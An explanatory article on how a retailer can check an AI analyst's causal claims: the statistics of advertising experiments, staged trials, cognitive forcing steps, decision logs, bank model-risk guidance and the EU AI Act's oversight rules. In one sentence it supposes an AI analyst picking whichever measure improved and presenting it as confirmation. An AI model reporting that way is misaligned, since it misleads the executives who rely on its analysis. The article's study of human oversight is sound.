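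The problem is that spending varies enormously from person to person, while an online ad costs very little per person and needs only a small effect to pay for itself. Lewis and Rao found that the standard deviation of sales was commonly ten times the average. Suppose the retailer's customers spend an average of 10 during a campaign, with a standard deviation of 100. The ads cost 0.20 per person, and the retailer keeps half of each extra sale before advertising costs. The ads break even if they raise average spending by 0.40, or 4%. With a million people in each group, the 95% margin of error for the return is

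1.96 × 100 × √(2 / 1,000,000) × 0.5 / 0.20 ≈ 0.69,

or 69 percentage points either way. A campaign that exactly breaks even could appear to lose more than half of its cost or to earn a large profit. Reducing the margin to 10 points would take about 48 million people in each group, more than many companies could ever reach.

Even so, observational estimates aren't a better choice, because existing differences between customers bias them most seriously when the true effect is small. Lewis and Rao consider this bias a crippling problem for common observational methods. An experiment at least has a margin of error that reflects its uncertainty. The retailer can also test a larger change, such as stopping the ads in some regions, or measure an outcome that varies less. Neither is certain to help, and a finance director may have to set the budget knowing only that the return is probably between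 −60% and +80%.

Even a large, well-run experiment may not explain a past event. If a payment outage caused last week's fall in revenue, a test this week may correctly find no difference between the old and new checkouts. The chief executive would learn that restoring the old one is pointless, but she still wouldn't know why revenue fell.

### When no experiment is possible

Sometimes a proper experiment isn't possible because there are too few regions, too little time or no way to run two versions together. Chou and colleagues at Netflix still ask what the ideal experiment would be in these cases. To answer, an analyst has to specify the action, the people it applies to and the outcome, which shows what assumptions must replace random assignment.

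The company can then act in stages. Suppose the new checkout runs in four countries, and the retailer can't run both versions in the same country. The chief executive could restore the old one in two of them, chosen at random, for three weeks. Comparing two countries with two others can't give a statistically significant result, but a mistake would cost much less. If restoring the old checkout everywhere would lose 10,000 a week, the trial would cost 15,000, while a permanent switch that nobody reviews would cost 520,000 a year. This approach works only if the company can reverse the action. A price cut is harder to reverse than a checkout change because customers remember the lower price.

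Before starting, she should write down a prediction that could fail. "Revenue will recover" is a poor one, because it would probably come true anyway. A useful prediction separates the possible explanations:

| Explanation | What should happen to mobile conversion |
|---|---|
| The new checkout rejects valid cards | It rises in the two countries that get the old checkout back, along with the share of card payments that succeed |
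| Demand is weakening | It stays low in all four countries |
| Last week was unlucky | It recovers in all four countries |

The prediction should include an amount and a deadline, such as a rise of at least 0.3 percentage points relative to the other two countries within three weeks. Otherwise, an AI analyst could find some measure that improved and present it as confirmation.

If the evidence doesn't favour any explanation, the company should record the cause as unknown. The retailer's report could state that mobile orders in four countries account for most of the fall, that the checkout and weakening demand are both possible causes, and that the records can't distinguish between them. An executive can still act on such a report, for example by having engineers fix any failing card payments, which is worth doing whichever explanation is correct.

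## Organising decisions so that AI advice is questioned

A technical test protects a company only if someone asks for it before the decision. A chief executive who has a confident explanation and a board meeting in an hour may not ask. Companies can make questioning more likely by changing when she sees the AI's answer, what evidence she needs before acting and who checks the answer. Researchers have run experiments on a few of these changes. The support for the others comes from reasoning or from practice in medicine and banking.

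### Steps that slow a decision down

A cognitive forcing function is a step at the moment of decision that interrupts a quick judgement and makes the person think. Doctors use checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" in this way. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested the idea with 199 people online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. Some participants saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others used one of three forcing designs:

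- They made their own choice, then saw the AI's suggestion and could change their answer.
- They waited 30 seconds for the suggestion, while a message claimed that the AI was processing the image.
- They saw the suggestion only if they clicked a button.

The table shows how often participants picked the right ingredient to remove:

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
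| Questions on which the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, participants followed it 64% of the time if they saw its suggestion immediately and 48% of the time with a forcing design. Even with forcing, they did much worse on these questions than people who had no AI. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that making a judgment before seeing the suggestion works better than just waiting for it.

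Forcing barely changed accuracy across all questions, perhaps because participants also rejected some good advice. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the scored questions. The averages in the table therefore imply that when it was right, participants picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time without forcing and 67% with it. This is a rough calculation, and the 5-point loss could be due to chance. If it is real, and p is the share of cases in which the AI is right, adding a forcing step changes accuracy by about

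19(1 − p) − 5p percentage points,

which is positive when p is below 79%. If accepting wrong advice costs a company three times as much as rejecting good advice, forcing is worthwhile up to about 92%. A company would need its own figures, since these come from a puzzle about food.

Forcing designs are also less convenient. Participants found them more complex and tended to give the lowest ratings to those that reduced overreliance most. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) warns that too much disruption can increase mental load and reduce performance. A 30-second wait hardly matters for one pricing decision a month, but staff who approve hundreds of refunds a day would look for a way around it.

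The benefit may not carry over to experts or harder decisions. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a study of 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing steps failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. Buçinca and colleagues found a similar pattern when they counted only answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement. When the AI was wrong, forcing raised the success rate from 2% to 11% among people who enjoy such thinking. Among the rest it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) adds that studies of overreliance have mostly used multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, whereas an executive asking why revenue fell has no list to choose from.

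### Writing down a judgement first

Buçinca and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made better decisions when they saw an AI's recommendation only after reaching their own decision. People who see the recommendation first tend to stay close to it, a tendency psychologists call anchoring.

Recording a judgement first also lets a company measure how much the AI changed it. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* describes a measure called weight of advice, which is usually calculated as

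weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (AI's estimate − first estimate).

In the invented lamp example, the retailer raised the price from 10 to 12 and sales fell from 1,000 lamps to 800. The chief executive initially thinks the price rise caused 100 of the 200 lost sales. The AI analyst attributes all 200 to the price, and she revises her estimate to 180. Her weight of advice is (180 − 100) / (200 − 100) = 0.8, which is reasonable if the AI is usually more accurate than she is, but worrying if she gives the same weight to good and bad advice.

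The procedure takes a few minutes, but it can make people too attached to their first answer. Buçinca and colleagues note that people may resist unrequested advice that contradicts their initial idea. The chief executive should therefore write down a range and a reason privately before reading the message. If she announced a position to her colleagues, she might later feel she had to defend it.

### Showing doubt, inviting dissent and training staff

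One of the non-forcing designs in the meal experiment showed how confident the AI was whenever it was uncertain. Participants who saw this did not perform significantly differently from those who saw only the explanation. The confidence statement gave them a reason to check the AI's advice but no quick way to do it.

How easy an answer is to check seems to matter more. According to *AI Watchdog*, five studies with 731 participants found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem. An AI analyst can make its arithmetic easy to check by linking each figure to the order records. It can't do this for a claim about the effect of a price change, because no record shows what the retailer would have sold at another price. Explanations are therefore likely to help least with claims about effects, which are the ones that most need checking.

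A message can at least include its assumptions where a manager will see them. *AI Watchdog* also describes research in which users found it easier to verify and correct a data analysis when it was divided into editable goals and assumptions. If the lamp report included the line "assumes demand for lamps was stable", a buyer who knew that a competitor had just opened could correct it. The report should also include at least one rival cause and an observation that would distinguish it from the proposed cause. This resembles the medical practice of making a doctor rule out an alternative, though listing rival causes has not been tested in the same way in business.

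Structured dissent gives one person the job of arguing against the proposed explanation. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* cites earlier research as showing that people over-rely on AI less when they must consider why its suggestion might be wrong. This appears to be the meal experiment, but none of the three forcing designs reported there required people to do that. The executives who became more cautious about Nvidia's share price after talking with peers had no appointed critic either. A critic can also talk a company out of a sound finding, as a language model did when researchers asked it for brutal criticism. One safeguard is to require the critic to name a check that could settle the disagreement, and to drop the objection if the check goes against it.

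Training reaches everyone at once, but Buçinca and colleagues report that in medicine, steps taken at the moment of decision improved diagnosis more than teaching doctors about their biases. The BCG consultants who were warned about wrong answers still failed to challenge them. Managers may still need training to tell an arithmetic claim from an effect claim, because they can't follow a rule about evidence without understanding its terms.

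| Practice | Strength of the evidence | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Judging before seeing the AI's answer | Moderate for simple tasks | Attachment to the first answer |
| Other forcing steps | Moderate for simple tasks, with a failure in psychiatric decisions | Delay, irritation and some good advice rejected |
| Stating the AI's confidence | Mixed | False reassurance if the number is wrong |
| Showing assumptions and rival causes | Limited but promising for editable assumptions, indirect for rivals | Longer reports |
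| Structured dissent | Indirect | Sound findings delayed or abandoned |
| Training or warnings alone | Weak | Staff time |

### Matching the evidence to the claim and the action

A company can require anyone who presents an insight to label it as an arithmetic, association or effect claim, and to state what the company would do because of it. The evidence required then depends on the label and on how hard the action would be to undo.

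| Claim | What it can justify | Evidence required |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Deciding where to investigate | Someone repeats the calculation and checks that the records are complete |
| Association | Forecasting while conditions stay the same | A comparison with normal variation, and a test on later data |
| Effect, with a cheap and reversible action | A limited trial | Written assumptions, a placebo test where possible and a prediction that could fail |
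| Effect, with a costly or lasting action | Full adoption | A randomised experiment, or a staged change with a comparison group if that is impossible |

A claim's label must depend on the action it is used to justify, not on its wording. "Lamp revenue fell mostly in France" is an arithmetic claim, but it becomes an effect claim as soon as someone uses it to justify cutting French prices. Otherwise, a manager could avoid the stricter requirements for effect claims by removing the word "caused" from a slide.

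The rule also allows urgent action on weak evidence when waiting would do more harm than a mistake. If the payment company reports that cards are failing, the retailer should switch to a backup immediately. The rule makes it harder to justify a permanent change as an emergency response to one bad week of revenue. It is based on the differences between the claims, not on an experiment showing that companies using it earn more.

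### The lamp price

Suppose the AI analyst recommends returning the lamp price to 10 because the price rise "drove" the fall in sales. Each lamp costs the retailer 6, and each buyer brings in another 5 of profit from bulbs and other goods. Monthly profit is then:

| | Lamps sold | Profit per lamp | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the price at 12 | 800 | 11 | 8,800 |
| Return to 10, and all 200 lost sales come back | 1,000 | 9 | 9,000 |
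| Return to 10, and 100 come back | 900 | 9 | 8,100 |

The price cut pays only if at least 178 of the 200 lost sales would return. Anyone can check the arithmetic behind the fall from 1,000 to 800, but the recommendation depends on a claim about what the cut would do, and a small error in that claim would turn a gain into a loss. If the lamp had cost 8 and its buyers bought nothing else, the cut would have lowered profit even if every lost sale came back, and nobody would have needed to investigate the cause. This calculation is worth doing before paying for better evidence.

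A price cut is hard to reverse, so the last row of the rule applies. Suppose the retailer's eight countries buy equal numbers of lamps, and the chief executive lowers the price in four of them, chosen at random, for three months. Those four will buy 300 more lamps than the others if the AI is right, or 150 more if her own first estimate is right. If her estimate is right, the trial would cost 1,050 in lost profit, while a permanent cut in all eight countries would cost 8,400 a year.

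Suppose the difference is 170 lamps. Random variation in individual purchases gives a margin of error of about 100, and ordinary differences between countries would widen it. The result counts against the AI's figure of 300. It doesn't quite exclude the break-even figure of 267, but keeping the price at 12 is the better choice on the evidence so far.

### Keeping a decision log

The company should record that result beside the original claim. Otherwise everyone will remember the trial as a pricing decision and forget that the AI overestimated the effect. A decision log needs only a few lines, most of them written before the decision:

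| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Claim and type | Effect: a price of 10 would restore all 200 lost monthly sales |
| AI's stated confidence | High |
| Chief executive's first estimate | 100 of the 200 |
| Action | Price of 10 in four random countries for three months |
| Prediction | AI: 300 more lamps than the other four; chief executive: 150 more |
| Result, added later | 170 more |

After enough entries, the company can check how often explanations marked "High" turn out to be correct. It can also check how often executives rejected correct advice, if it logs the advice they ignored. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* treats these as separate measurements.

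The log will mislead leaders if it counts a recovery in revenue as confirmation of an explanation, since revenue usually recovers after an unusually bad week. Each entry should end up marked as supported, contradicted or unresolved. If later evidence supports 12 of 50 explanations, contradicts 8 and leaves 30 unresolved, the software was right in 60% of the resolved cases. Those cases may have been easier than the rest, and its accuracy across all 50 could be anywhere from 24% to 84%.

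A better method is to choose some explanations at random and test them properly, whether or not anyone doubts them. Even then, 12 correct out of 20 gives a 95% confidence interval for accuracy of roughly 36% to 81%, so a single company may need years to measure accuracy precisely. A software update can also make older entries less relevant. The log can still reveal large problems sooner, such as a "High" label that is right less than half the time.

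### Independent validation in banks

Banks have long had procedures for checking models that influence large decisions. In the United States, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued joint guidance in 2011. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation adopted it in 2017, and the three regulators replaced it in April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines model risk as the potential for financial harm from models, including harm from decisions based on their output. An accurate model can carry high risk if people misuse it, as when the retailer used a sound churn score to choose who should receive a discount.

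The central practice is effective challenge, meaning critical analysis by people who have the expertise to find faults, enough independence to be objective and enough standing in the organisation to get changes made. Validation normally takes place before the bank first uses the model, and has three parts:

- Conceptual soundness, which concerns the design, assumptions and choice of data.
- Outcomes analysis, which compares the model's output with what happened.
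- Ongoing monitoring, which checks whether the model still works when products, customers or markets change.

If a bank must use a model before validating it, the regulators suggest limiting its use and telling the people affected about its weaknesses. They apply the same principles to vendors' software, even when the code is kept secret.

The regulators expect the guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors won't criticise a bank solely for not following it. It covers statistical models such as a churn score but not simple arithmetic such as a contribution table. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, so it wouldn't cover an AI analyst. That month, the OCC announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the three regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of such systems.

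The OCC addressed part of that gap in November, when its *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US government's new name for AI, introduced a framework for bank examiners. In the framework itself, the OCC (2026) suggests that controls could become stricter as the consequences of failure grow. A simple agent that can start payments may therefore need more control than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* (2026) lists whether a decision can be reversed among the factors that examiners may consider. It also explains that the framework creates no new requirements and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it.

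Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) points out that a single validation may not be enough for an AI system whose answers vary between runs or change after a new prompt or model update. Retailers face the same problem, so after each major update the retailer should retest the system on a fixed set of past questions, with known answers where possible.

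Regulatory guidance shows what supervisors consider sound practice, but it isn't evidence that banks that follow it make better decisions. The principle of independence is still useful to a company without a validation department. A finance analyst who doesn't report to the pricing team could check the lamp explanation, provided she can see the order records, question the managers about past price changes and delay the cut if the evidence is weak.

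### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, mentions automation bias by name. The company that supplies such a system must enable the people overseeing it to understand its limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. It must also enable them to "remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on that output (European Commission, *Article 14*).

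Awareness of automation bias is a modest aim, because warnings seem to achieve little. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal effects of naming the bias and argue that the causes of the bias don't match how the Act divides responsibility between suppliers and users. For example, a supplier can design a clear screen, but the company using it decides how many cases a reviewer must approve each hour.

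Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on its intended use. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas, including employment, education and essential services, and the compliance website Agent Liability EU gives recruitment screening as an example. Leaseurope, a trade association for leasing companies, notes that assessing the creditworthiness of individuals is also high-risk. If the retailer used AI to screen job applicants or to decide which shoppers could pay in instalments, Article 14 would probably apply. Annex III does not list explaining a fall in revenue or recommending a lamp price, so much internal analytics falls outside the high-risk rules.

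Some uses within the listed areas are also exempt. William Fry's *High-Risk AI in Financial Services* (2026) lists narrow procedural tasks and improvements to work that a person has already completed. But according to the legal website datenrecht.ch, the Commission's draft guidelines treat human oversight as a duty for high-risk systems, so adding a human reviewer doesn't change a system's classification. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded (2026) reports that the Commission scheduled the final guidelines for the end of 2026.

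The high-risk duties don't apply yet. Under amendments that took effect in July 2026, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they now begin on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in Annex III and on 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products. Systems in use before those dates generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of August 2030.

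The amended Article 4 of the EU AI Act applies to ordinary business analytics. Companies that supply or use AI systems must take measures to support AI literacy among the staff who work with them, though they don't have to guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. As one of these measures, a European retailer could train managers in what each kind of claim can justify.

### When human review becomes a formality

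Requiring a person to approve an AI's output often protects less than it appears to. Johannes Walter, an economic researcher quoted in IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, warns that "too many people perceive human oversight as a panacea". In the meal study, for example, people who could reject every suggestion still found the right ingredient only 8% of the time when the AI was wrong. Reviewers of the immigration analyses also passed work that supported opposite conclusions.

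Regulators still ask about human involvement. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, October 2026) reported that American supervisors were asking banks whether people remained involved in key decisions. A bank could truthfully answer yes even if an employee just clicked "approve" 300 times a day. According to Steptoe, the OCC's framework calls for reviewers in high-consequence uses to have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene.

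A reviewer who reads only the AI's summary is likely to accept its assumptions. Adding a second reviewer who reads the same summary helps less than a manager might expect. Suppose each reviewer would catch 30% of wrong explanations. Together they would catch 51% if their mistakes were independent, but still only 30% if they both missed the same ones. The retailer would gain more by giving one reviewer the order records and asking for her own estimate before showing her the AI's answer.

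Reviewers also need time. If the retailer receives 200 root-cause messages a year and someone spends 15 minutes on each, the reviews take 50 hours. The same 50 hours would allow five hours for each of the ten messages that recommend a costly or lasting action. The evidence rule makes this possible, since the company uses most of the other messages only to decide where to look.

A company can test its review process by occasionally inserting an explanation it knows to be wrong, then removing it before anyone acts on it. It should mix in sound explanations too, because a reviewer who rejects everything would catch every planted error. Ten planted errors are too few for a precise estimate. If a reviewer catches three, her true rate could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. But ten are enough to show a serious problem if she catches none.

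Some errors will get past even a good reviewer. If nobody recorded that demand was weakening before the price rise, an expert with plenty of time might still accept the AI's explanation. The company can limit the damage from such errors by acting on a smaller scale, for example by changing the price in four countries instead of eight. If reviewers keep missing planted errors even with better information and more time, the company should stop treating their approval as evidence that an explanation is correct.
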